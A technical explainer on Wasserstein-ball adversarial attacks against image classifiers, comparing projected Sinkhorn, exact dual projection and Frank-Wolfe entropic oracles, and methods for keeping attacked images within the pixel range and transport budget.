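The failure at γ = 5·10⁻⁵ probably comes from the β update, which evaluates exp(wⱼ/γ). The largest pixel values in this test are around 0.005 after scaling, so the exponent would be about 100, and single precision overflows when the exponent exceeds about 88.7. At γ = 10⁻⁴ the exponent is about 50, which is within range. Solving the equivalent equation u + log u = log(sⱼ/γ) + wⱼ/γ for u would avoid this overflow, but convergence would still be slow at small γ.

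### Why the entropy term wins near the original image

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* explains the error with a uniform image, in which every pixel has the value 1/n. Suppose that w is equal to x. The correct projection is x itself, so the squared distance in the objective should be zero. The cheapest plan leaves all mass where it is, with n diagonal entries of 1/n, and its entropy sum is

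n·(1/n)·log(1/n) = −log n

For two uniform images, this is the highest value the sum can take, so it is the worst for a minimizer. Spreading each pixel's mass evenly over the whole image would lower the sum to −2·log n. The entropy term therefore rewards moving mass even when nothing needs to move.

The two terms also differ greatly in scale. For n = 784 and γ = 1/1000, γ·log n is about 0.0067. If w differs from x by 10% of every pixel's value, the quadratic term at z = x is ½·784·(0.1/784)², or about 0.0000064, roughly a thousand times smaller. The quadratic term is larger far from x, and the projection is more accurate there. The mismatch grows with resolution, because log n increases while the quadratic term for the same relative change shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This fits the paper's experiments, which use a γ of 1/1000 or a little less on MNIST, 1/3000 and 1/10,000 on CIFAR-10, and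 1/100,000 and 1/200,000 on ImageNet.

The difference in scale doesn't by itself show that the projected image is wrong. On a perfectly uniform image, the mass that neighbouring pixels exchange largely cancels out, so z can stay close to x. But the exchanged mass still counts towards the transport budget, which leaves little for changing the image. In the two-pixel example, w = (0.52, 0.48) is 0.02 away from x, well within the radius of 0.1, so the exact projection is w. The regularized plan moves about 0.056 one way and 0.044 back. This uses the whole budget of 0.1 for a net change of 0.013, which a one-way move would achieve using 0.013.

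### Small steps are pulled back

PGD repeats this loss at every step. If the attacker in the two-pixel example keeps adding 0.02 to the first pixel and subtracting 0.02 from the second, the net change after projection grows from 0.013 to about 0.035. It stops there because the projection now removes exactly what each new step adds, so more iterations won't help, even though the image is only about a third of the way to the boundary. With steps of 0.1, the search settles at about 0.096, close to the full radius.

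The recovery formula, z = w − γ·β, shows why step size matters on larger images too. The projection moves the image back by γ·β, and the search stops moving when this equals the step, so β is then the step divided by γ. If β is small, the plan moves mass in almost the same way for pixels the attacker wants to brighten as for those the attacker wants to darken, and most of the mass it moves cancels out.

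For a digit with a total mass of 100 and γ = 1/1000, a signed gradient step of 0.1 in pixel value becomes 0.001 after scaling, so β settles at +1 for pixels to brighten and −1 for pixels to darken. At equal distance, the plan sends e², or about 7.4, times as much mass to a pixel to brighten as to one to darken. With a step of 0.01, the ratio is only e⁰·², or about 1.2. Lowering γ tenfold would restore it to 7.4 if the iterations still converged. This calculation assumes that the signs of the gradient stay the same from step to step, which they may not do in a real attack.

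The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* are consistent with this. With step sizes of 0.01 or 0.001, PGD with projected Sinkhorn made almost no progress, and its images stayed around the centre of the ball. Step sizes of 0.1 and 1.0 made progress, but the loss fluctuated heavily between iterations. A step size of 1.0 also caused overflow on many batches, so the main comparisons used 0.1, the value Wong and colleagues had chosen.

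Even at 0.1, the attack uses only a small part of its budget. On the first 100 MNIST test images, with ε = 0.5 and γ = 1/1000, the attacked images were at an average Wasserstein distance of 0.110 from the originals, or 22% of the radius. Hu and colleagues likewise found that the original attack often used less than half of the budget.

The regularization also has visible effects. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the outlines of objects and that a large γ blurs the projected image. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* attributes the outlines to the entropy term as well. In a flat region, neighbouring pixels exchange equal amounts of mass and nothing changes. At an edge, bright pixels send more mass than they receive, so the edge softens and its shape shows up in the perturbation. In a test with a different attack that also has an entropy term,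 γ = 10⁻³ altered only a few scattered pixels, while γ = 10 produced the outlines. The outlines are therefore, at least in large part, a product of the approximation rather than a property of Wasserstein perturbations.

Larger steps compensate for some of the error without a new projection method. Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term, added a limit on pixel values, and let a single step change a pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. For a digit of mass 100, that is 60 times the step Wong and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also replaced the signed gradient with the L2 direction, which keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Both changes made the attack stronger. However, larger steps require more computation, because the Sinkhorn iterations take longer to converge when w is further from the ball.

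## Exact projection and Frank-Wolfe steps on the transport plan

Projected Sinkhorn has to jointly find a new image and a transport plan that produces it. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu search over transport plans alone and compute the attacked image from the plan. This simplifies the constraints enough to allow both an exact projection and a Frank-Wolfe attack that needs no projection.

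### Searching over plans instead of images

Every transport plan that starts from the original image x produces a new image. The new value of pixel j is all the mass that ends up there, which is the sum of column j of the plan. The image can therefore drop out of the list of unknowns, and the attacker's problem becomes:

maximize ℓ(z, y) over Π, where zⱼ = Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every pixel i
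- Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ ≤ δ
- Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair

An image is within Wasserstein distance δ of x exactly when some plan produces it at a transport cost of at most δ, so this search covers the same images as before. Checking a plan only requires adding up its rows and its transport cost, which is much easier than solving a linear program to check whether an image is in the ball. The formulation leaves out the constraint that no pixel may exceed 1, so the attack has to enforce it at the end.

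One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for the whole plan. The derivative of the loss with respect to Πᵢⱼ is gⱼ, the derivative with respect to pixel j of the new image. It doesn't depend on i, because a unit of mass brightens pixel j by the same amount wherever it came from.

Searching over transport plans adds no new places to get stuck, even though it has n² unknowns instead of n. Wu, Wang and Yu argue that the larger search is no more likely to get stuck because the reformulation only puts a fixed linear layer, the column sum, in front of the network. There is also a direct proof. Suppose the search has reached a plan where no move towards another allowed plan raises the loss to first order. The allowed plans produce every image in the ball, and the gradient depends only on the current image, so no move towards another image in the ball raises the loss to first order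 either.

### Alternating projections

PGD on the plan first takes a gradient step of size η:

Gᵢⱼ = Πᵢⱼ + η·gⱼ

It then replaces G with the nearest allowed plan, the one that minimizes ½·Σᵢⱼ (Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)². "Exact projection" here means finding the nearest plan, which need not produce the nearest image. PGD over plans doesn't need the nearest image, but the random-noise test that exposed projected Sinkhorn's errors did, so the paper used a full search over plans that minimized the squared distance between images for that test.

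The allowed plans are the overlap of two simpler sets. One contains the plans with nonnegative entries and the right row sums, and the other contains the plans that cost at most δ. Each set has a fast projection. For the cost limit there is even a formula, which subtracts a multiple of C:

Π − (max(Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ − δ, 0) / Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²)·C

Dykstra's algorithm, a general method for projecting onto an intersection of convex sets, alternates between the two projections. Before each one, it subtracts the change that the same projection made in the previous round. Without this correction, the alternation could converge to an allowed plan that is not the nearest to the starting point.

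Wu, Wang and Yu tried this first. For a random 10 × 10 image, whose plan has only 10,000 entries, the constraint violations shrank slowly. Wu reports that the error took a few hundred iterations to start falling by a steady factor per iteration, and that even then the factor was not impressive. This was too slow for PGD, which needs a new projection at every step.

### One price for moving mass

The transport budget is the only constraint that links the rows of the plan. The dual projection removes it by attaching a price λ ≥ 0 to each unit of transport cost:

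½·Σᵢⱼ (Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)² + λ·(Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ − δ)

Completing the square turns this into

½·Σᵢⱼ (Πᵢⱼ − (Gᵢⱼ − λ·Cᵢⱼ))² + terms that do not contain Π

For a given price, then, the best plan is the one nearest to G − λC among all nonnegative plans with the right row sums. Each row is now a separate problem. If v is row i of G − λC, the solution is

Πᵢⱼ = max(vⱼ − θ, 0)

where the number θ makes the row sum to xᵢ. This is the standard projection onto a simplex, the set of nonnegative vectors with a fixed sum. Sorting the entries of v gives θ in O(n log n) time, so the whole plan takes O(n² log n).

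It remains to find λ. The dual function, which gives the minimum of the priced problem for each λ, is concave, and its derivative is the transport cost of the best plan minus δ. If the best plan at some price costs more than δ, the price is too low. If it costs less, the price is at least high enough. The method can therefore use bisection, testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer. The interval starts at 0 and ends at an upper bound that the paper proves:

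λ ≤ (2·max |Gᵢⱼ| + max xᵢ) / (smallest Cᵢⱼ with i ≠ j)

For any larger λ, the diagonal entry in each row i of G − λC exceeds every other entry in that row by more than xᵢ, so the simplex projection puts all of the row's mass on the diagonal. No mass moves and the transport cost is zero, so λ cannot be too low.

If projecting the rows of G is enough to satisfy the budget, bisection drives λ to 0 and the row projections give the answer. The paper recommends computing the final plan from the upper end of the last bisection interval, because that plan's transport cost never exceeds δ.

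### Two small projections by hand

Let x = (1, 0), let the transport cost between the two pixels be 1 per unit of mass, and let δ = 0.25. Suppose a gradient step has made the first row of G equal to (0.3, 0.7) and the second row zero. The second pixel has no mass to send, so its row in the plan stays zero. The upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier for the transport-cost constraint is (2·0.7 + 1)/1 = 2.4, and bisection proceeds as follows.

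| λ | First row of G − λC | First row of the plan | Transport cost | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (0.3, −0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 to 1.2 |
| 0.6 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 0.9 | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 | finished |

At λ = 1.2, for example, the two entries sum to −0.2, so both must rise by 0.6 for the row to sum to 1, which gives (0.9, 0.1). At λ = 0.9, the transport cost equals the budget, so the first row of the projected plan and the attacked image are both (0.75, 0.25).

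The dual projection also avoids the stall seen with projected Sinkhorn, where the net change to the two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5) stopped at about 0.035. With the same budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.02, the first gradient step on the plan gives the rows (0.52, −0.02) and (0.02, 0.48). The simplex projection changes the first row to (0.5, 0) and leaves the second alone. The image becomes (0.52, 0.48) at a transport cost of 0.02, so the projection keeps the full net change of the step. After five steps the image is (0.6, 0.4), on the boundary of the ball, and none of the budget has been used to swap equal mass between the pixels.

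### A linear oracle for the same set

The Frank-Wolfe attack needs the plan that is best for a linear approximation of the loss. With Hᵢⱼ = −gⱼ, its oracle has to solve:

minimize Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Hᵢⱼ

over the same allowed plans. Unlike the one-line oracles for Lp balls, this is a linear program with n² unknowns, and general solvers take too long.

A price on transport again reduces the problem to one unknown. The dual problem is to maximize

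−λ·δ + Σᵢ xᵢ·minⱼ (Hᵢⱼ + λ·Cᵢⱼ)

over λ ≥ 0. The inner minimum has a simple meaning: the mass at pixel i goes to the pixel j where the gradient, minus λ times the transport cost, is highest. At a low price, mass travels to wherever it raises the loss most. At a high price it stays put. The best price is never above 2·max |Hᵢⱼ| divided by the smallest off-diagonal cost, so bisection works here too.

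The trouble comes in turning the price back into a plan. An appendix to *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* shows this with x = (1, 0), unit cost between the pixels, δ = 0.5 and a first row of H equal to (1, −1). Moving mass to the second pixel lowers the objective, and the budget allows half of it to move, so the right plan has first row (0.5, 0.5). The dual function is −λ/2 + min(1, λ − 1), which is highest at λ = 2. At that price the first row of H + λC is (1, 1). Staying and moving now look equally good, so every split of the mass solves the priced problem. That includes (1, 0), which wastes the budget, and (0, 1), which costs twice the budget. (The appendix attaches the labels for these two cases the wrong way round.)

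If a small rounding error ξ turns the row into (1 + ξ, 1 − ξ), the Lagrangian problem has the unique solution (0, 1), and the attack produces an image outside the ball. For the original row, we can break the tie by requiring the transport constraint to hold with equality whenever its Lagrange multiplier is positive, which gives (0.5, 0.5). But on a real image this can require solving a linear system for all the tied entries, which is poorly suited to a GPU, and the method remains sensitive to rounding.

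Another fix would be to take a weighted average of the plans at the two ends of the bisection interval. The plan at the lower multiplier has a transport cost of at least δ and the plan at the higher multiplier has a transport cost of at most δ, so some weighted average of the two has a transport cost of exactly δ. In the example, weighting (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally gives the right answer. As the interval shrinks, the average approaches the optimum of the linear program. Wu, Wang and Yu instead added an entropy term.

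### The entropic version

The modified oracle solves:

minimize Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Hᵢⱼ + γ·Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·log Πᵢⱼ

with the same constraints. Each price now has one best plan:

Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ·exp(−(Hᵢⱼ + λ·Cᵢⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp(−(Hᵢₖ + λ·Cᵢₖ)/γ)

This rule is a softmin that divides the mass of pixel i among all destinations and gives most of it to those where Hᵢⱼ + λ·Cᵢⱼ is lowest. Each row automatically has the right sum. As γ approaches 0, the dual problem becomes the piecewise linear one above.

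In the example with H = (1, −1), the entropic rule with γ = 0.001 gives (0.5, 0.5) at λ = 2. If bisection stops at a λ that is 0.0001 too high, the plan is about (0.525, 0.475), which is slightly off but within the budget. Without the entropy term, the same error would leave all the mass in the first pixel.

Bisection finds the price as before, with a slightly different upper bound:

λ ≤ max(0, 2·max |Hᵢⱼ| + γ·log(Σᵢⱼ xᵢ·Cᵢⱼ/δ)) / (smallest Cᵢⱼ with i ≠ j)

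The entropic dual has a second derivative, so Newton's method is possible and might be faster, but Wu, Wang and Yu found that it sometimes failed to converge. When γ is small, the dual still has nearly sharp corners, and a Newton step can overshoot them.

After each call to the oracle, the attack averages the oracle's output with the current plan, giving the output a weight of 2/(t + 1) at step t. The first weight is 1, so the oracle's first output replaces the initial plan entirely. After T steps, the plan is a weighted average of all T outputs, with weights in the proportions 1, 2, …, T, so later gradients count for more. The attacker has no step size to tune, although a schedule chosen for a particular network might do better.

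Both attacks divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry at every step. In PGD, this lets one step size work across images. In Frank-Wolfe, it doesn't change the solution of the plain linear program, but it keeps the strength of γ relative to the gradient constant.

### Why entropy does less harm in the oracle

Projected Sinkhorn balances its entropy term against ½·‖w − z‖², which is tiny when the search is near the original image. The Frank-Wolfe oracle balances its entropy term against a gradient normalized so that its largest entry is 1 throughout the search.

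The two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) shows the difference at the same entropy weight, γ = 0.1. With a budget of 0.1 and a normalized gradient of (1, −1), the oracle's Lagrange multiplier for the budget constraint is about 2.14. This moves 0.1 of mass from the second pixel to the first, while only a fraction of about e⁻⁴¹ of the first pixel's mass moves the other way. The first Frank-Wolfe step therefore reaches (0.6, 0.4), the boundary point that projected Sinkhorn could not approach with small steps.

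In a real image most gradient entries are far below 1, so some spreading can remain. Because the entropy term has a limited range, the entropic answer with k × k windows is worse than the best linear value by at most γ·log(k²) per unit of mass. For 5 × 5 windows and γ = 0.001, the value used in the experiments, that is about 0.003. Any allowed plan can gain at most 2ε per unit of mass, because moving a unit by one pixel improves the objective by at most 2. At ε = 0.1, a typical MNIST radius, the possible gain is 0.2, so the entropy error is minor. At ε = 0.001, the smallest CIFAR-10 radius, the possible gain is 0.002, so the bound does not guarantee any gain. The real error is probably much smaller, since theory for entropic linear programs shows that it falls exponentially as γ shrinks.

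A small γ slows down projected Sinkhorn but not the oracle. Bisection takes about the same number of steps at any small γ, and subtracting the largest exponent in each row before exponentiating prevents overflow. The same γ of 0.001 worked for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The oracle is still an approximation, and Wu lists only the dual projection as exact.

### Iterations and running time

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* compares the computation each method needs. The iteration counts in the table are averages per projection or oracle call. The ranges cover the different radii and the values of γ at which projected Sinkhorn ran without numerical errors.

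| | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Entropic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per iteration, full plan | O(n²) | O(n² log n) | O(n²) |
| Operations per iteration, k × k windows | O(nk²) | O(nk² log k) | O(nk²) |
| Known convergence rate | none | linear | linear |
| Iterations, MNIST | 80–116 | 15 | 15 |
| Iterations, CIFAR-10 | 33–79 | 15 | 15 |
| Iterations, ImageNet | 42–72 | 15 | 15 |

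The constant 15 comes from bisection. Gradient normalization keeps the starting upper bound between about 2 and 3 in practice. Fifteen halvings shrink an interval of length 3 to about 0.00009, just below the stopping threshold of 0.0001. The search also stops if the transport cost comes within 0.0001 of the budget. For a digit with a total mass of 100 and ε = 0.1, the budget is 10, so this tolerance is negligible.

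Although the dual projection has an extra logarithmic factor, its iterations on the P100 GPU used for the main experiments were five to seven times as fast as those of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. The oracle was two to three times as fast as the dual projection, because it does no sorting. Combining the MNIST speeds with the iteration counts at γ = 1/1000 suggests that one run of projected Sinkhorn took roughly 27 to 43 times as long as one dual projection.

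These ratios depend on the hardware. On an RTX 2080 Ti, an iteration of projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than an iteration of the dual projection on ImageNet, but it still took at least twice as long as an iteration of the oracle. The dual projection would keep an advantage there only because it needs fewer iterations.

With 5 × 5 windows, the new attacks store the plan as a table with one row per pixel and 25 columns, one for each destination in the window. A GPU can then sort or exponentiate all rows in parallel. The plan's column sums are harder to compute in this layout, but neither method needs them during bisection.

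A fast projection helps little if the attack needs many more steps to raise the loss. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe with the default schedule raised the loss quickly, especially in the first few steps. PGD with the dual projection converged slightly faster, but only with a well-chosen step size. A step of 0.01 worked best, 0.001 was very slow, and 0.1 and 1.0 made the loss fluctuate. PGD's final attack was also usually slightly stronger, which Wu, Wang and Yu attribute to its exact projection and to the untuned Frank-Wolfe schedule. They still used Frank-Wolfe for adversarial training, which has to attack every training image repeatedly.

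Both attacks use much more of the ball than projected Sinkhorn does. In the MNIST test at ε = 0.5, projected Sinkhorn's images were at an average distance of only 0.110. The average was 0.493 for PGD with the dual projection and 0.428 for Frank-Wolfe, before any correction of the pixel range. One would expect Frank-Wolfe to fall short because it averages moves in different directions, which partly cancel.

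### Guarantees for a non-convex loss

The loss of a neural network is not a concave function of the image, so Wu, Wang and Yu claim only that PGD with the dual projection converges to a stationary point, where no small allowed change raises the loss to first order. Such a point may be a saddle point or a local maximum far below the highest loss in the ball. If the loss were concave, PGD would converge to that highest loss. For Frank-Wolfe, they refer to general convergence theory, and the entropy term adds a further approximation.

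Exact projection therefore removes only one cause of failed attacks. Restarts and other loss functions, the usual remedies on Lp balls, are just as relevant here.

### Other Wasserstein solvers since 2020

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) avoids the n² entries of the plan by running PGD on flows, which record only the net mass moved between neighbouring pixels. A 28 × 28 image has 1,512 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, compared with 614,656 entries in a full plan. Projecting a flow also takes far less computation than projecting an image onto the Wasserstein ball. In initial experiments, with at most 30 iterations for each attack, the average time per image was about 160 times shorter than with projected Sinkhorn. The attack was weaker, though, because its successful perturbations were about 1.2 times as large.

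For one-dimensional signals, *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) computes the projection by gradient descent, which adds time to every attack step. It reports that its attack has a higher success rate than L∞ PGD in most cases. To match the two attacks, it sets the L∞ radius to the largest change in any Wasserstein example, for instance 0.2 for a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. This compares two threat models, so it doesn't show how good the solver is.

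*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2025) presents the recent method most similar to the entropic oracle. It also replaces the loss with a linear approximation, adds an entropy term and searches over plans with fixed row sums. It differs from the Frank-Wolfe attack in three ways.

- It moves all the way to each new solution instead of averaging. This is safe if the loss is convex in the input, because the linear approximation then never overstates the loss. The paper's convergence proof assumes such a loss, which holds for a linear classifier with logistic loss but not for deep networks in general.
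- It adjusts the transport price with a safeguarded Newton step, as projected Sinkhorn does, instead of bisection.
- It applies one budget to the average transport cost over a batch, so the attack can spend more on some images than on others. An individual image may therefore lie outside the ball that a per-image attack would have to respect.

The paper's main equivalence result also uses a cost of 2 for moving a unit of mass between any two different pixels. With this cost, the Wasserstein distance between images with equal mass becomes the L1 distance. Moving mass by one pixel then has the same cost as moving it by ten, which removes the main reason for using a Wasserstein threat model on images.

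In the MNIST experiments, Bertolace and colleagues attacked linear classifiers that separate 0 from 1 or 3 from 8. Their attack lowered accuracy more than the one-step fast gradient sign method did for the same average absolute change, mainly when that change was small. This is weak evidence for their solver, because the sign method changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount and so does badly when attacks are compared by total absolute change. Their solver took an average of 7 outer and 56 inner iterations, and they did not compare it with the dual projection or the entropic oracle.

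*A Sinkhorn-type Algorithm for Constrained Optimal Transport* (2024) provides a more general tool by extending entropic transport solvers to problems with additional inequality constraints. The attacker's oracle is in the same broad class of entropic linear programs, but its final image is not fixed in advance.

Several other recent "Wasserstein attacks" solve a different problem, because they apply the Wasserstein distance to a whole dataset. The mass they move is the probability attached to each image, and an ordinary norm measures how far an image moves. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) defines a projection that first finds the best matching between original and attacked test images. The matching took too much computation, so the experiments paired each image with its own perturbed version. With that pairing, the projection rescales all the perturbations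 by the same factor.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) keeps several candidate attacks for each image and assigns each one a probability, under a transport limit for the whole dataset. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) alternates between gradient steps and reassigning attacked samples to original ones. In its two-sample example, training stays at its starting point until one reassignment produces a useful gradient. These methods may be good at finding the worst dataset within a transport limit, but their accuracies can't be compared with those of the pixel-level attacks because they don't measure how much brightness moves between pixels or how far.

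## Keeping attacked images within the pixel range and the budget

When an attack moves mass into a bright pixel, the pixel's value can rise above 1, which makes the image invalid. Most attack code clamps the image, replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0. Clamping can take an image out of a Wasserstein ball, although it never takes one out of an Lp ball.

### Why clamping is safe for Lp balls

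Every pixel of the original image lies between 0 and 1, so if an attack pushes a pixel outside that range, clamping moves it back towards its original value. Clamping never makes a pixel's change larger, so it never increases any Lp distance from the original image.

Clamping can still weaken an attack, as *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows for the L1 ball. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), the radius is 0.5 and a gradient step proposes the change (0.6, 0.3). Projection onto the L1 ball subtracts 0.2 from each entry, which gives (0.4, 0.1). Clamping then cuts the first entry to 0.1, because pixel values cannot exceed 1, and the total change falls to 0.2. Projecting onto the ball and the pixel range together gives (0.1, 0.3), a total change of 0.4. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the joint projection improved almost every L1 attack tested.

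### Lost mass counts as moved mass

Clamping an image from a Wasserstein ball to the pixel range removes mass. If the distance is defined only between images of equal mass, as in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, the distance between the clamped image and the original is undefined. Scaling both images to mass 1 makes the distance defined, but it can be much larger than the ball's radius.

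Suppose that in a row of 12 pixels, pixels 1, 2 and 12 are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). An attack that ignores the upper limit of 1 moves 0.3 from pixel 1 to pixel 2, so the three values become 0.7, 1.3 and 1. The total mass is 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Clamping cuts pixel 2 back to 1 and lowers the total mass to 2.7. After scaling to mass 1, pixel 1 has lost 7.4% of the mass and pixels 2 and 12 have gained 3.7% each, pixel 12 only because the total fell. The shortest transport that produces this change moves 3.7% of the mass by one pixel and 3.7% by eleven, so the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.44. Multiplying the clamped image by 3/2.7 would restore the lost mass, but it would also push pixels 2 and 12 up to 1.11, above the limit.

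Projected Sinkhorn has no upper limit on pixel values, so Wong and colleagues' code clamps the projected image afterwards, which can put it over budget. This seldom mattered, because the attack often used less than half of its budget. Hu and colleagues built stronger attacks that reached the boundary. With the original projection followed by clamping, their images were over budget by 50% on average, and in some cases by more than 200%.

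### A pixel cap inside the projection

Hu and colleagues' repair adds the upper limit to the projection itself. Projected Sinkhorn works on images scaled to mass 1, where a white pixel has the value

r = 1/‖x‖₁

For a digit with a total mass of 100, r is 0.01. (The paper's formula has w in place of x. This looks like a slip, since the attack multiplies the projected image by the mass of x.) The new problem is to minimize the same regularized objective as before, under the same constraints and one more:

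zⱼ ≤ r for every pixel j

This adds a fourth group of dual variables, with one φⱼ ≥ 0 for each pixel. The formula for the transport plan stays the same, as do the updates for α and ψ, but the projected image becomes

zⱼ = wⱼ − γ·(βⱼ + φⱼ)

As before, let sⱼ stand for Σᵢ exp(αᵢ − ψ·Cᵢⱼ − 1). The best βⱼ and φⱼ for the current α and ψ then follow in one pass:

1. Assume that pixel j ends up exactly white. Its column of the plan must then sum to r, so βⱼ = log(r/sⱼ) and φⱼ = (wⱼ − r)/γ − βⱼ.
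2. If this φⱼ is at least zero, the assumption was right, and both values stand.
3. If it is negative, the pixel stays below white without any cap. Set φⱼ to zero and compute βⱼ with the Lambert function, as in the original method.

The paper's pseudocode sets negative values of φⱼ to zero before checking whether φⱼ is negative, so as printed it never uses the formula for white pixels. Instead, it alternates between updating β and φ, which increases the same dual function but may take more passes.

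Suppose that an image has two pixels of value 0.9, that ε = 0.1 and that moving mass between the pixels costs 1 per unit. Scaled to mass 1, the image is (0.5, 0.5) and the cap r is about 0.556. If a large gradient step gives w = (0.8, 0.2), projected Sinkhorn with γ = 0.1 returns about (0.6, 0.4), which is (1.08, 0.72) in pixel values. Clamping would turn this into (1, 0.72) and lose 0.08 of mass. With the cap, the projection returns (0.556, 0.444), or (1, 0.8) in pixel values, so the 0.08 that doesn't fit into the first pixel stays in the second.

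The stopping rule matters too, because the constraints hold fully only once the iterations have converged. Hu and colleagues accept a projection when the plan's transport cost exceeds ε by at most 1% of ε and the pixel values of the scaled image sum to 1 within 0.01. For a digit of mass 100, the second tolerance allows an error equal to the mass of one white pixel, so the images are only approximately valid. For adversarial training, where speed matters more than strict validity, they loosen both thresholds to 0.1.

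The cap slows convergence, so each projection starts from the final dual variables of the previous PGD step (a warm start). Hu and colleagues timed the variants on the whole MNIST test set, with a standard classifier and one P100 GPU, and recorded the average radius at which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Time in minutes | Average radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with clamping | 34 | 0.443 |
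| With pixel cap | 78 | 0.460 |
| With pixel cap and warm starts | 38 | 0.460 |
| With cap, warm starts and stronger gradient steps | 38 | 0.135 |

Warm starts remove nearly all of the extra time. The cap itself raises the average radius by only 4%, as expected for an attack that stays well inside the ball. The stronger gradient steps, which need the cap, then cut the average radius by more than two thirds.

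Very large steps can make the projection slow and numerically unstable. Against the MNIST classifier that Hu and colleagues trained, the attack took 1.8 hours when one step could change a pixel by 2% of the total mass, 2.5 hours at 6% and 3.0 hours at 8%. Beyond 8%, the iterations ran into numerical problems. Going from 6% to 8% did not lower accuracy at any of the five radii they tested. For small radii, they also limit the step to ε/2, since moving far more mass than the budget allows only slows convergence.

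### One correction at the end

The problem was worse for Wu, Wang and Yu because their attacks don't limit how much mass a pixel can receive. On the first 100 MNIST test images at ε = 0.5, PGD with the dual projection produced pixel values as high as 4.12 and put up to 15.8% of an image's mass above the white level. Frank-Wolfe reached 3.96 and 10.4%, and even projected Sinkhorn reached 1.47 and 3.6% before clamping.

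Their repair is a separate projection, which they run once on the attack's final plan G:

minimize ½·Σᵢⱼ (Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)²

subject to the usual constraints on the plan and

Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j

A solution always exists, because the plan that moves nothing satisfies every constraint. As in the dual projection, a price λ enforces the transport budget. Each pixel j now also has a price μⱼ ≥ 0 for receiving mass. For given prices, the best plan comes from projecting each row of

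Gᵢⱼ − λ·Cᵢⱼ − μⱼ

onto the nonnegative rows that sum to xᵢ. If pixel j still receives more than 1, μⱼ has to rise.

In the two-pixel example, an attack that ignores the cap could end with the rows (0.9, 0) and (0.18, 0.72), which produce the image (1.08, 0.72). Setting μ₁ = 0.08 changes the rows to (0.86, 0.04) and (0.14, 0.76), so the second pixel sends less mass to the first, and the first sends some back. The image is (1, 0.8), as it was with Hu and colleagues' cap, and the transport cost is still 0.18, which equals the budget.

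With many pixels, there are many multipliers to find. The solver alternates between a bisection for λ and about 10 or 20 accelerated gradient steps for μ. It needs a few hundred of these rounds to satisfy the pixel limit to three decimal places. This is too slow to run at every PGD step, so *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* recommends the correction only as post-processing.

In the same MNIST test, post-processing brought the brightest pixel down to 1.00003. It also reduced the attacked images' average distance to the originals, from 0.493 to 0.445 for PGD and from 0.428 to 0.399 for Frank-Wolfe.

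### What validity costs the attacker

Post-processing usually makes some successful attacks fail, because it searches for the nearest valid plan without using the classifier's loss. The table gives standard classifiers' accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Dataset and radius | PGD before | PGD after | Frank-Wolfe before | Frank-Wolfe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 48.3 | 67.5 |
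| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 16.9 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The largest change is on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where accuracy under PGD rises by 20.8 points. Wu, Wang and Yu attribute this to the many white pixels in MNIST digits. Almost all of a digit's mass is in its strokes, and mass can move only within a 5 × 5 window, so many of the pixels it could move to are already full. The larger radius probably also contributes, since ε = 0.1 on MNIST allows a hundred times as large a share of the mass to move as ε = 0.001 does on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.5 the MNIST classifier has so little robustness left that the correction makes no difference. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so a single image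 changes accuracy by one percentage point.

For images that the threat model allows, 63.4% is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but 42.6% is not. The gap has two possible causes. For some test images, every successful attack may need pixels brighter than white. For others, a valid attack may exist, but the search missed it because it ran without the brightness limit. Applying that limit at every step should help with the second group.

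A rough comparison suggests that this group isn't large on MNIST. Averaging the post-processed PGD results over all radii implies that the attack needs a radius of about 0.13 for a typical digit, close to the 0.135 that Hu and colleagues report with the cap in every step. But the two attacks also differ in their projections and gradient steps, which could be hiding an effect of the cap.

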